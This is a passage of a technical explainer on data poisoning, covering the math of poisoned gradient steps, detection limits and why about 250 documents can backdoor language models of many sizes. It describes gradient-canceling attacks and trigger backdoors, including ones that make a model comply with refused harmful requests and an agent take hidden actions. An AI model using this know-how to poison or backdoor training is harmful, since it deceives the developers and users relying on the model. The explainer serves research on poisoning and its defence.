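|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 6.1% | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.34 | 0.996 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 10.7% | 0.16 | 0.08 | 1.55 | 0.996 |
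| 0.04 | 1 | 26% | 0.38 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 0.996 |
| 0.02 | 2 | 64% | 0.68 | 2 | 10 | 0.996 |

### Testing the Max GradDistWarp point

Wang and Cheng use this framework for their third target, the noisy step. They define the Max GradDistWarp Trigger as the point that maximises the trade-off function between the clean and poisoned distributions. But the trade-off function is a miss rate, so maximising it selects the poison that is hardest to detect. In the running example, that poison would be a copy of a clean point, which would change nothing.

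Their Lemma 4 then gives the trade-off function as 1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − d), which is the power of the test, but a trade-off function should give the miss rate. When d = 0, the two distributions are identical, so a test with a false alarm rate of a = 5% misses 95% of poisoned steps, yet the formula gives 5%. The formula also rises with a, which a trade-off function never does. Notation may explain the slip, since some textbooks write β for the power of a test and others for its miss rate. The two errors cancel, because maximising the power is the right goal and means making d as large as possible.

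Lemma 9 says that for a fixed δ, the privacy budget ε increases with d. This is correct, although the proof ends with a loose argument about which terms dominate. Let A = −ε/d + d/2 and B = −ε/d − d/2, and let φ be the standard Gaussian density. Wang and Cheng's expression for the rate at which ε grows with d is

[φ(A)(ε/d² + ½) − e^ε φ(B)(ε/d² − ½)]/(e^ε Φ(B)).

Since e^ε φ(B) = φ(A), the numerator is φ(A), which is always positive. In the running example, ε grows by about 4.3 for each unit of d.

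The lemma is better supported than Wang and Cheng's interpretation of it, which is that an attacker could force noisy gradient descent to use more of its privacy budget. If the learner limits every example's gradient, the guarantee already covers the worst point anyone could add, so poison cannot push d above μ. If the learner doesn't limit gradients, no finite μ covers every possible point, even without an attacker. Auditors plant well-chosen points, called canaries, to reveal how much of the budget a step uses, but these points can't increase the μ of a valid guarantee.

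The formula for d in Lemma 10 has a stray factor of √γ in the denominator. Wang and Cheng correctly define the noise on the weights as γσ, so the learning rate should cancel. With the extra factor, the running example would have d = 1.26 instead of 0.4, and the best test would appear to catch 35% of poisoned steps instead of 11%. The formula also wrongly implies that a smaller learning rate makes poison easier to detect. The factor is the same for every candidate point, so it does not affect which one is best.

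Lemma 11 reuses the recipe for the Max GradWarp Trigger. In the running example that recipe produces a copy of a clean point, so d is zero and the true cost in privacy is zero as well. The lemma nevertheless claims a lower bound on the budget,

ε ≥ 0.69 + ln(δ − Φ(μ/2)),

where μ is their value of d. Φ(μ/2) is at least one half, so whenever δ is below one half the formula takes the logarithm of a negative number. For μ = 0.4 and δ = 0.00001, that number is −0.579.

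The mistake is a sign error in the proof of Lemma 12. Rearranging the curve for δ gives e^ε = (Φ(A) − δ)/Φ(B), but Wang and Cheng write δ − Φ(A) in the numerator. Larger values of δ do not fix the bound. Since δ cannot exceed 1, δ − Φ(μ/2) is at most one half, and the right-hand side is never above zero. Even where the formula is defined, it gives only a zero or negative lower bound on ε, which every privacy budget satisfies.

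A valid lower bound follows from Kulynych and Honkela's expression for ε. For any false-alarm rate a at which the power exceeds δ,

ε ≥ ln([Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) + d) − δ]/a).

In the running example, the bound is 0.76 at a false-alarm rate of a = 5% and 1.27 at a = 0.1%. It reaches the exact value of 1.55 at about a = 0.002%. As of August 2025, Wang and Cheng had posted only the original version of their paper, dated 24 May 2024, with no corrections to these lemmas.

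Their main idea for the noisy step still holds. Because σ is the same for every candidate and in every direction, the point with the largest d also has the largest gradient shift. The best poison against the noisy step is therefore also the best against the deterministic step. Within the limits of the running example, that is the attacker's original point, (−1, +1).

This equivalence fails if the noise is stronger in some directions than in others. Suppose the gradient noise has standard deviation 0.1 along one weight and 0.01 along another. A shift of 0.04 along the first has d = 0.4, and a shift of 0.02 along the second has d = 2. The shorter shift is much easier to detect, so an attacker who wants to move the weights as far as possible would choose a different poisoned point from an auditor who wants the most detectable shift.

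### Detectability and harm

Adding more noise makes the poison harder to detect but doesn't reduce its average push on the weight. The noise has mean zero and doesn't depend on the data, so it cannot cancel that push. Raising σ from 0.02 to 0.4 reduces the power of the best test from 64% to about 6%, but the average weight after the step stays at 0.996 (last column of the table).

Noise can raise the loss more than poison does in a single step. The loss on the clean points of the running example is (1 − w)². With σ = 0.1, a noisy step on clean data raises the expected loss from zero to 0.0001, and the poison adds another 0.000016. But the noise is equally likely to push the weight up or down, whereas the poison pushes it down every time the learner repeats the step from w = 1. Repetition also gives an observer more evidence, so poison that is hard to detect in one step may be obvious over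 a whole training run.

A large d does not imply harm either. Suppose the model has a second weight, currently zero, for an input feature that is zero in all ordinary data. If an added point has a 1 for that feature, a 0 for the other, and a label of 1, its gradient on the second weight is −2. Among 100 examples, the shift is 0.02. With σ = 0.001, d is 20 and the test is almost always right, but the model's predictions on ordinary inputs do not change. An honest but unusual record with the same gradient as a poison point gives the same d, so a large d is not evidence of intent either.

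The test also assumes an observer who knows far more than most defenders, who usually have no clean copy of the dataset and don't know which point the attacker added. The 10.7% is therefore the highest detection rate anyone could achieve from that one step at a 5% false-alarm rate. This limit doesn't apply to detection in general, because a defender can also examine the poisoned dataset itself, which has no added noise. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Warren, 2025) argues that poison which achieves its purpose must leave a statistical link between the clean and poisoned data. The paper proposes a test for that link and supports it with a mathematical guarantee and experiments.

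Checks on the finished model can miss serious harm even when nobody has added noise. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) fine-tuned language models on seemingly harmless text that carried a bias. Scores on three tests typically changed by no more than 0.1 percentage points, because the poison barely affected the reasoning and coding abilities the tests measured. But when the bias was a stereotype about laziness and social class, the share of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's open-ended answers that GPT-4o judged biased rose from 18.8% to about 80%.

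## What happens when the distorted step is repeated?

Over thousands of training steps, fixed poison pushes the weights in much the same direction each time. As the weights move away from the clean minimum, the clean examples pull them back harder, until the two forces balance and training settles.

### Where the weights settle

In the running example, the average gradient is 2w − 2 over the 99 clean points and 2w − 1.96 over all 100. The poisoned gradient is therefore zero at w = 0.98 instead of w = 1. With γ = 0.1, each deterministic step covers a fifth of the remaining distance, so after t steps from w = 1 the weight has fallen by

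0.02(1 − 0.8^t).

The first step accounts for 0.004 of this fall, and all later steps together account for 0.016. At w = 0.98, the 99 clean points have gradients of −0.04 each, which exactly cancel the poison point's gradient of 3.96. The clean loss there is 0.0004, up from zero.

The same balance gives a general formula. Let H be the curvature matrix of the clean loss at its minimum. Moving the weights by a small vector u changes the clean gradient by about Hu. The weights come to rest when this change cancels the gradient shift, which happens at

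u ≈ −ρH⁻¹(g_poison − g_clean).

The clean loss rises by about ½uᵀHu, so the increase grows with the square of the poison fraction ρ. Ten copies of the attacker's point raise ρ from 1% to 9.2% and move the resting point to 0.817. The clean loss there is 0.034, about 84 times as high as with one copy.

The formula holds only for small ρ because it leaves out the curvature that the poison adds. The poisoned point (−10, +1) has a curvature of 200, compared with 2 for a clean point. The formula predicts that this point lowers the weight by 1.1, but the actual decrease is 0.55 because the poison's gradient shrinks quickly as the model begins to fit the point.

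Because the shift in the weights depends on the inverse of H, flat directions are the most vulnerable. A gradient shift of 0.04 eventually moves the weights by 0.02 where the curvature is 2, and by 2 where the curvature is 0.02. The clean loss rises 100 times as much in the flat direction, but the damage takes longer to appear. With γ = 0.1, the weights cover only 18% of the flat direction's full shift of 2 in the first 100 steps. BadGD would rank two poison points with equal gradient shifts as equally damaging, but their lasting harm can differ greatly.

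### Tracing one example through training

Statisticians use nearly the same formula, called an influence function, to estimate how removing a training example would change the weights. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, write this response as H⁻¹∇ℓ, where H is now the curvature of the whole training loss. At w = 0.98, the formula predicts that removing the attacker's point would raise the weight by 0.01 × 3.96/2 = 0.0198, compared with a true increase of 0.02.

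The usual derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training finds it, which is unrealistic for deep networks. An alternative is to follow the response r from step to step. If H_S is the average curvature of the current batch, then

r′ = (I − γH_S)r + (γ/B)∇ℓ,

where the last term appears only when the batch contains the example. Each step shrinks the old effect along curved directions, and each new appearance of the example adds to it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that influence functions approximate the result of this recursion after long training, under assumptions that do not include convexity.

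They also treat the trained model as a random draw, since the starting weights and the batches differ from run to run. Removing an example can change the spread of the possible models without changing their average much. In a small regression task, the example whose removal changed the distribution most was not the one whose removal moved the average prediction most. Removing it made the runs disagree far more. Anyone who compares only average predictions would miss poison that has this kind of effect.

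Influence functions use only the final weights, so they cannot account for when an example appeared in training, as *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) points out. Timing matters a good deal if the learner stops using the poisoned data. In the running example, ten steps on clean data then shrink the displacement from 0.02 to 0.002.

An attacker who controls the timing can exploit the same forgetting. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) considers logistic regression trained on a stream, one example at a time. The attacker wants the final weights to be within a small distance of a chosen target and may insert points anywhere in the stream. If the learner's only defence is a limit on the length of each input vector, the number of points needed grows only logarithmically with the required precision.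 The attacker puts them at the end of the stream, where each one moves the weights part of the remaining distance to the target.

### Adding the noise

Noise keeps the weights moving. Merad and Gaïffas (2023), in *Convergence and concentration properties of constant step-size SGD through Markov chains*, prove that the distribution of the weights still converges if the learning rate is constant, the loss is smooth and strongly convex, and the gradient estimates are unbiased with variance that does not grow too fast. *Stationary Behavior of Constant Stepsize SGD Type Algorithms* (2021) surveys similar results for some non-convex losses. Poisoned data can still meet these conditions, because a gradient drawn at random from the poisoned dataset is an unbiased estimate of the poisoned loss's gradient. The weights then settle just as reliably, but around a minimum of the poisoned loss instead of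 the clean one.

In the running example with σ = 0.1, each step multiplies the distance from the resting point by 0.8 and adds noise with standard deviation 0.01. The long-run variance v satisfies v = 0.64v + 0.0001, which gives a standard deviation of 0.0167. The weight ends up around 1 in clean training and around 0.98 in poisoned training. The signal-to-noise ratio of the final weight is therefore 0.02/0.0167 = 1.2, three times the one-step value.

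An observer who sees every step learns more. In this example, the clean and poisoned gradients differ by 0.04 at every value of w, so each step gives an independent test with d = 0.4. To combine the steps, the observer adds their log likelihood ratios. Over T steps, the gap between the sum's clean and poisoned means grows in proportion to T and its standard deviation in proportion to √T, so d for all T steps together is 0.4√T. The table gives the power of the best test at a 5% false-alarm rate.

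| Steps | d, final weight only | Power | d, every step | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 11% | 0.40 | 11% |
| 5 | 0.85 | 21% | 0.89 | 23% |
| 25 | 1.20 | 33% | 2.0 | 64% |
| 100 | 1.20 | 33% | 4.0 | 99% |

Bok, Su and Altschuler (2024), in *Shifted Interpolation for Differential Privacy*, prove a general version of the levelling-off. Let c be the factor by which one step shrinks the distance between two sets of weights. For smooth, strongly convex losses, the ratio for the final weights after t steps is at most

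√[(1 − c^t)/(1 + c^t) × (1 + c)/(1 − c)]

times the worst one-step ratio. For learning rates that are not too large, some pair of datasets reaches this limit exactly, and the running example, with c = 0.8, has the same factor of 3. In a direction with curvature 0.02, c is 0.998 and the factor rises to about 32, so flat directions preserve evidence of poison for much longer. Without strong convexity or a limit on the region the weights can explore, the ratio can keep growing.

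The difference is large in practice. Bok and colleagues trained a regularised logistic regression on handwritten digits for 200 passes and bounded its privacy loss with a related result for learners that cycle through fixed batches. At δ = 0.00001, standard step-by-step accounting with Gaussian differential privacy gave ε = 83.8, while their bound for the final weights gave ε = 7.6.

The learning rate, which cancels in a single step, matters for the final weight. The poison displaces the resting point by 0.02 whatever γ is, but a smaller γ reduces the scatter around it. The long-run ratio in the running example is

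0.4√[(1 − γ)/γ],

or 1.2 for γ = 0.1 and 4.0 for γ = 0.01. Training more gently gives a more accurate weight, and the poison is easier to see in it. Langevin noise behaves in the opposite way, with a long-run ratio that hardly depends on γ: 0.27 for γ = 0.1 and 0.28 for γ = 0.01.

After one step, the noise raised the expected clean loss more than the poison did. When the step is repeated, the poison eventually contributes more, 0.0004 compared with 0.00028 from the noise.

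### Why averaging does not help

Learners often average the weights over many steps to smooth out the noise. In the running example, once training has settled, the average over T steps has a standard deviation of about 0.05/√T. Over 10,000 steps that is 0.0005, but the average is still centred on 0.98, so averaging doesn't remove the poison's effect. It does make the poison easier to detect, because the average's signal-to-noise ratio is about 0.4√T, which provides nearly as much evidence as watching every step.

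Wang and colleagues, who treat poison as a vector ζ added to each random gradient, prove how much this costs in general. They assume that

- the clean loss F is convex;
- the weights stay within distance D of the origin;
- the clean random gradients are unbiased and their average squared length is at most G²;
- no ζ is longer than Z.

The learner takes T steps with γ = D/[√T(G + Z)] and averages the weights. The expected clean loss then exceeds the minimum by at most

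5D(G + Z)/(2√T) + 2D × (average length of ζ).

The two terms differ because the two kinds of error combine differently over repeated steps. By convexity, the excess loss at weights w is at most ∇F(w)·(w − w*), where w* denotes the best weights. The learner uses a random gradient instead of ∇F(w), but its random error has mean zero and drops out of the expectation. The poison ζ need not have mean zero and can point the wrong way at every step. Since w and w* are at most 2D apart, each step can add as much as 2D times the length of ζ to this bound.

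If the lengths of ζ add up to no more than about √T over the whole run, the poison adds little to the ordinary error of training. If the average length stays constant, longer training cannot remove the error that the poison adds. No other algorithm could avoid this problem, because a matching lower bound shows that for some convex loss and some poison, every method has an excess loss of order 1/√T plus the average length of ζ.

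The theorem's bound is very loose for the running example. With weights between −1 and 1 and ζ = 0.04, its second term is 0.08, while the true excess loss is 0.0004. The bound is loose because it also covers losses with no curvature to pull the weights back. Suppose the clean loss is 0.03w on the same interval, so the best weight is −1. Poison that adds −0.04 to the gradient reverses its sign and sends the weight to +1, where the excess loss is 0.06. With curvature, as in the running example, the excess loss is proportional to the square of the amount the poison adds to the gradient, rather than to the amount itself.

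Experiments with linear models on handwritten digits fit the √T threshold fairly well. Wang and colleagues varied the number of training examples from 500 to 60,000 and saw the error curves begin to behave differently at a total corruption of about 250, close to the square root of 60,000.

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, make the same distinction between noise and bias for models that learn a sequence of tasks. They study learners that limit how far each new task can move the weights, and show that no such method can guarantee convergence in every case if a fixed share of tasks contains poison that shifts the average of the data. Convergence is still possible if the poison has mean zero and its size grows more slowly than the number of tasks. Zero-mean poison can also prevent convergence if it is frequent and grows large enough.

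### Wider networks

Wang and colleagues extend their guarantee to networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through. They train only the hidden layer, use each example once and assume that a related infinitely wide network could separate the classes with a margin. The guarantee covers three kinds of poison:

- An attacker may alter some inputs a good deal if the total length of the changes over all n examples is at most of order √n.
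- An attacker may alter every input if each change is tiny, with a limit that shrinks as the network gets wider.
- An attacker may flip labels at random if the expected number of flips is about √n or less.

In each case the network must be wide enough to learn the task but not too wide. For large changes to some inputs, the maximum width is proportional to n/S², where S is the total length of the changes. This limit arises because the proof's bound on how much a changed input affects the loss grows with the square root of the width.

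In Wang and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits and small photographs, convolutional networks trained on clean data became more accurate as their width increased from 10 to 100,000. On poisoned data, accuracy rose, levelled off and then fell. In their conference slides, the researchers present the vulnerability of extremely wide networks as the main lesson. This lesson is based on the experiments, because the theorems guarantee success only up to a certain width and, as the researchers acknowledge in the paper, do not prove that extra width does harm.

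### Choosing where training comes to rest

An attacker can also choose the weights they want the learner to reach, then craft poisoned examples whose gradients cancel the clean gradients at those weights. Lu and colleagues use this idea in an attack called gradient canceling. The attacker starts with copies of random clean examples and repeatedly adjusts their inputs to make the combined gradient at the chosen weights as small as possible. The learner then trains from scratch on the clean and poisoned examples.

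Some targets require many poison points under the logistic loss, whereas a single point with an extreme label was enough under the squared loss. Suppose the attacker in the running example wants w = −1, which misclassifies every clean point. Each clean point has a gradient of −0.731 there, and a poison point can contribute at most about +0.28, so the attacker needs at least 260 poison points to cancel the gradients of the 99 clean ones.

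Lu and colleagues chose damaging targets using a method that edits a trained model's weights directly. The table shows how many percentage points of test accuracy the model lost from this editing and from retraining with the poisoned data. The amounts of poison are relative to the clean data, so 100% means that half the training set is poisoned.

| Model and data | Clean accuracy | Lost with 3% poison | Lost with 10% | Lost with 100% | Lost by direct editing | Threshold for the target |
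|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, digits | 92.4% | 23.0 | 63.8 | 67.0 | 70.9 | 115% |
| Convolutional network, digits | 99.1% | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 | 24.8 | 98% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 | 21.7 | 129% |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.7% | 13.2 | 16.1 | 20.2 | 24.8 | 108% |

With 3% poison, two earlier attacks on ResNet-18 removed about 6 points of accuracy or less. Gradient canceling removed more than twice as much, even though 3% was far below the threshold. The threshold is therefore the amount of poison the attacker needs to reach one particular set of weights, and serious damage can begin with much less. It is also only a guide for these datasets, because it comes from the two-class formula. The minimum that Lu and colleagues prove for many classes is about a quarter of the threshold for the digits and CIFAR-10, and about an eleventh of it for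 TinyImageNet.

A zero gradient at the target does not guarantee that training will end there, because a deep network's loss has many stationary points and some are unstable. The attack is also weaker without unusual inputs. When Lu and colleagues restricted the poison to the range of the clean data, 10% poison reduced logistic regression's accuracy by 27 percentage points instead of 64.

### Does the damage always grow with the square?

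Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, prove the quadratic law under explicit conditions and then report language models that do not follow it. Their proof assumes that the clean and poison losses are analytic near the clean minimum, meaning that each equals its own Taylor series there. The clean loss must curve upwards in every direction, and the loss used for evaluation must have its minimum at the same point. If G is the curvature of the evaluation loss and g = g_poison − g_clean, that loss rises by

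½ρ²gᵀH⁻¹GH⁻¹g,

plus terms of order ρ³ and higher. Analytic functions allow only whole-number powers of ρ, and the term in ρ itself vanishes because the evaluation loss is flat at its minimum. In general, then, a fractional exponent means that one of the assumptions has failed.

To measure the exponent, Halder and colleagues trained language models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text. They inserted documents in which a fixed string of unusual characters was followed by either random text or French translations of English documents. They paired each poisoned model with a clean one that had the same design, training schedule and number of tokens, then compared their perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) on clean text.

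The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed a power law, Cρ^a, with a non-integer exponent. Cutting the poison tenfold reduces the damage a hundredfold if a = 2, but only about sixteenfold if a = 1.2. The fitted exponent drifted during training, so it had no universal value. At the end of the planned training budget, it was higher for larger models. However, the comparison by size is complicated because the paper's table gives the largest model 39.9 billion tokens, about twice what the paper's budget formula implies.

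One assumption clearly fails in such experiments, because language models stop training before they reach a minimum. In the running example, five clean steps from w = 0 bring the weight to 0.672, and five poisoned steps bring it to 0.659. The poison raises the clean loss by 0.0090, more than 20 times its effect at the end of training. For a poison fraction ρ, the increase is 0.88ρ + 1.81ρ², which is almost proportional to ρ when ρ is small. Early poison can also help. Starting from w = 2, the same push speeds up the descent and lowers the clean loss after five steps.

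### The heavy-tailed explanation

Halder and colleagues argue that unfinished training alone does not explain the exponents of their stronger models. Their explanation is a trade-off that depends on a cutoff τ. A learner that ignores everything beyond τ loses some of the clean signal, and this error shrinks as τ^(−β). Raising τ also admits more of the poison, whose effect grows as ρτ^κ. The two errors balance when τ is proportional to ρ^(−1/(β+κ)). The loss depends on the square of the error, so the exponent is

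a = 2β/(β + κ).

For β = 2 and κ = 1, a is 4/3. If the clean signal had no heavy tail, β would be infinite and a would return to 2.

In language models, they propose, training time acts as the cutoff. After time T, measured as the sum of the learning rates, training has covered a fraction 1 − e^(−λT) of the distance in a direction with curvature λ. It has nearly finished in directions where λT is large and has barely begun where λT is small. Longer training reaches flatter directions, where it picks up more of the clean signal but also gives the poison more leverage. The argument needs several assumptions:

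- Near a late point in training, the loss is close to quadratic and Adam's scaling of the gradients is constant.
- The inverse curvature 1/λ has a heavy tail, so that the share of directions with curvature below x is proportional to x^α for small x.
- In the flattest directions, the remaining clean signal, the poison's influence and the curvature of the evaluation loss all follow power laws too.
- The clean error shrinks faster than the poison's influence grows.
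- Training lasts about as long as the time at which the two errors balance.

A test of the heavy tail on a model with 168 million parameters, after 3 billion tokens of training, gave an estimate of about 0.33 for α. This supports one assumption at one point in training, and α alone does not determine the exponent a. The paper presents the mechanism as plausible but possibly not the only one.

The assumption about training time is the hardest to reconcile with the experiment. The theory predicts the exponent when training time increases as the poison fraction falls, but the experiment compared different poison fractions at the same training time. At a fixed time, the leading terms of Halder and colleagues' local model add up to a multiple of the poison fraction ρ plus a multiple of ρ². Over a limited range, this sum can look like a fractional power. For example, ρ + 30ρ² grows about 31-fold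 between ρ = 1% and ρ = 10%, the same as a power law with exponent 1.49. This simpler account would not explain the exponents below 1 that Halder and colleagues describe in their smaller models. Training each model for a time matched to its poison fraction would test the heavy-tailed theory more directly.

In theory, the law may also change when poison is very rare. Halder and colleagues solved a regression model in which each example carries information about one weight and the sizes of the clean examples have a heavy tail with exponent q. The learner chooses the cutoff that minimises the damage. With many examples per weight, the poison is spread thinly across all the weights, and the law's exponent is 2 − 2/q. With only a few examples per weight, most weights receive no poison, but a single poisoned example can dominate the weight it affects, and the law's exponent is q/(q + 2).

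For q = 2 these exponents are 1 and 0.5, and simulations matched both. With an exponent of 0.5, cutting the poison fraction a hundredfold reduces the damage only tenfold. If some directions in a language model depend on very few examples, a law measured at high poison fractions could underestimate the harm from much smaller ones.

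## Why can a fixed number of poisoned documents affect models of very different sizes?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 documents could plant a backdoor in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). For the largest models, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. By the mixture identity, k poison points contribute a share k/(n + k) of the average gradient, so a fixed number of them should matter less as the clean dataset grows. Researchers therefore used to state an attacker's budget as a percentage of the training data. The identity is still correct, but it describes a single step, and training on a larger dataset takes more steps.

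### 250 documents in 72 models

Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. For each of these eight combinations, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data. They repeated every setting with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

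Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. A backdoored model writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish. The attack's strength was measured by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output. At an increase of 50, the text was already visibly damaged. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size.

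In the standard runs, larger models were trained on larger datasets, so their ability to learn from fewer examples could have hidden some of the effect of dilution. The extra runs on half and double the text avoided this problem and gave similar results, but they varied the amount of data only fourfold.

The fine-tuning experiments, which trained existing models further on smaller datasets, covered a wider range of dataset sizes. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. Over the same range of dataset sizes, this attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to reach an 80% success rate. The formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to these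 runs implies that an attack on a dataset 100 times as large needs only about 17% more poisoned examples.

### More data, more steps

Suppose the learner goes through the data once in batches of B. There are (n + k)/B steps, and in an average step the poison contributes γk/(n + k) times its gradient. Holding the gradients fixed, the total push over the whole pass has size

(n + k)/B × γk/(n + k) × g_poison = (γk/B) × g_poison.

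How much the poison moves the weights doesn't depend on the size of the clean dataset, because each poison point appears in exactly one batch. There it moves the weights by γ/B times its gradient, however many clean batches come before or after.

This calculation covers the push from poisoned documents but leaves out how clean steps counteract it. In the running example, each clean step removes a fifth of any displacement, so the effect of a rare push soon disappears. But clean examples hardly ever contain a trigger, so clean steps do little to undo a push that only changes how the model responds to that trigger.

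Adding a second weight b to the running example shows the difference. The model now predicts wx + bz, where z is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Training has reached w = 1 and b = 0, and every clean point has z = 0. The attacker adds points with x = 1, z = 1 and y = −1 to teach the model to reverse its answer when the trigger is present. At first, such a point has a gradient of 4 for each weight, so with γ = 0.1 and B = 10 it lowers both weights by 0.04.

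Ten clean batches then undo about nine tenths of the change in w but leave b at −0.04, because every clean gradient on b is exactly zero. If the poison points are far enough apart for w to recover, each one moves b 2% of the remaining way to −2. The trigger reverses the answer once b passes −1, which takes 35 poison points whether the clean dataset has a million examples or a billion. By contrast, 35 copies of the original attacker's point, which has no trigger, would lower the resting point of w by only 0.00007 in a dataset of a million.

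Clean examples that contain the trigger counteract the poison. Suppose m of them have x = 1, z = 1 and the correct label, while the rest of the data keep w near 1. The weight b then settles at −2k/(m + k), which reverses the answer only if k is greater than m. The poisoned examples therefore have to outnumber the clean examples with the trigger, not the whole clean dataset. If the trigger were a common phrase, m would grow with the dataset and a fixed number of poisoned examples would stop working.

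This explanation is a hypothesis that the main experiment cannot fully test. In the two-weight model, the number of poison points needed is proportional to B/γ, the batch size divided by the learning rate. Developers usually train larger models with larger batches and lower learning rates, which should raise that number. Souly and colleagues do not report the batch sizes or learning rates of their 72 models, so the paper does not show whether B/γ stayed constant.

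The optimizer also matters, and most language models are trained with Adam. If only poisoned batches produce a gradient on some weight, a larger batch shrinks both the gradient and the running average by which Adam divides it, so the factor 1/B largely cancels. Real weights also receive gradients from clean text, so the dependence on B is probably somewhere between 1/B and none.

### Testing the explanation

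Souly and colleagues vary these factors separately in some of their smaller experiments, several of which use Pythia, a public family of language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. They took a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 clean batches and trained each copy on poisoned data at the same learning rate. Each copy learned the language-switching backdoor after about four fully poisoned batches, so the amount of earlier clean data made no difference, as the calculation predicts.

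The results from fine-tuning Llama were less clear-cut. When the poisoned examples came last, 100 or more of them worked but 20 did not, and the attack needed fewer after 1,000 clean examples than after 10,000. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this difference, but they suggest that the clean examples move the weights to a place where the poisoned behaviour is harder to learn.

As expected, an attack needs more poisoned examples when the learning rate is lower, but the increase is less than proportional. Reducing GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning-rate setting by a factor of 16 raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. If the number were inversely proportional to the learning rate, it would have risen to 320.

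In the Pythia experiments, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total when poisoned batches contained a larger share of poison. Plain gradient descent in the two-weight model predicts a slight effect in the opposite direction. Five poison points in one batch move b 10% of the way to −2, and five in separate batches move it 9.6%. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poison, so packing the examples into fewer steps wastes some of them. Adam could be one reason, because with it a gradient five times as long doesn't produce a step five times as long, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

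Density would rarely matter in a real attack on a large training run. With batches of 4 million tokens, training a 13-billion-parameter model on its 260 billion tokens would take 65,000 steps. The 250 poisoned documents would nearly always fall in different batches, so the noise would have the separate spikes described earlier rather than a Gaussian shape.

The two-weight model does not account for forgetting, because its clean data never reduce b. In Pythia, at least 1,700 further steps of clean training slowly weakened the backdoor. When all the poison came first in Llama's training, fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples afterwards nearly removed the backdoor. Real networks use the same weights for many purposes, so training on clean text can weaken a backdoor even if the text doesn't contain the trigger.

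In a large enough dataset, forgetting would limit the fixed-number rule. Suppose each step shrank b by one part in 100,000. With a poison point every 1,000 steps, b would settle near −1.3 and the trigger would still work, but with one every 10,000 steps, b would settle near −0.3 and the trigger would fail. The share of poison would then matter again. The experiments don't show how much larger a dataset would have to be for this to happen.

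### When clean data strengthen the poison

Adding clean data can even make a backdoor work better. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 5,000 lists of numbers while instructed to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, and every request for a list came from a user called Michael. A fresh copy of the same model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German.

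The researchers then mixed in 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the model gave 72% of its answers in German when the prompt mentioned Michael, and none when it did not. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps did not have this effect. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, success peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned and fell to zero when all were.

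The same thing happened in an image classifier, without one model teaching another. Clarke and colleagues added a white patch to 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The classifier then mistook 9.8% of patched pictures of other digits for a 7. Adding 9,000 unpatched, correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 raised that rate to 60.5%.

Their explanation is that the trigger and the task always appear together in the poisoned examples, so training on them can't establish which of the two goes with the unusual behaviour. The two-weight model shows a mild version of this. If the learner trains only on poison, w and b receive equal gradients and each falls by 1, to w = 0 and b = −1. With plenty of clean data, w stays at 1, so b, the weight on the trigger, has to fall to −2 to fit the same poison, twice as far as without the clean data.

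Even with contrast, however, poisoning still requires a minimum number of poisoned examples. In another experiment, fine-tuning on obsolete bird names made a model write as if it lived in the 19th century. One model used this style in 77.3% of its answers to the trigger name after training on 600 poisoned examples and 20,000 clean ones, compared with 7.7% when 100 of the same total number of examples were poisoned.

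The minimum number of poisoned examples also varies with the behaviour. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs with a backdoor that makes an AI agent take a hidden action. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, and even 750 failed when they made up 49% of the data. The number of clean examples ranged only from 795 to 3,181, so this is a narrower test of dilution than those by Souly and colleagues. The results do support the idea that contrast matters, because when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, 20 of the 27 successful backdoors were also triggered by more than 2% of ordinary prompts, compared with 5 of 36 otherwise.

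### Harder behaviours and larger models

A backdoor that works right after pretraining may not survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. When Souly and colleagues imitated that training by teaching their poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, the backdoor almost vanished.

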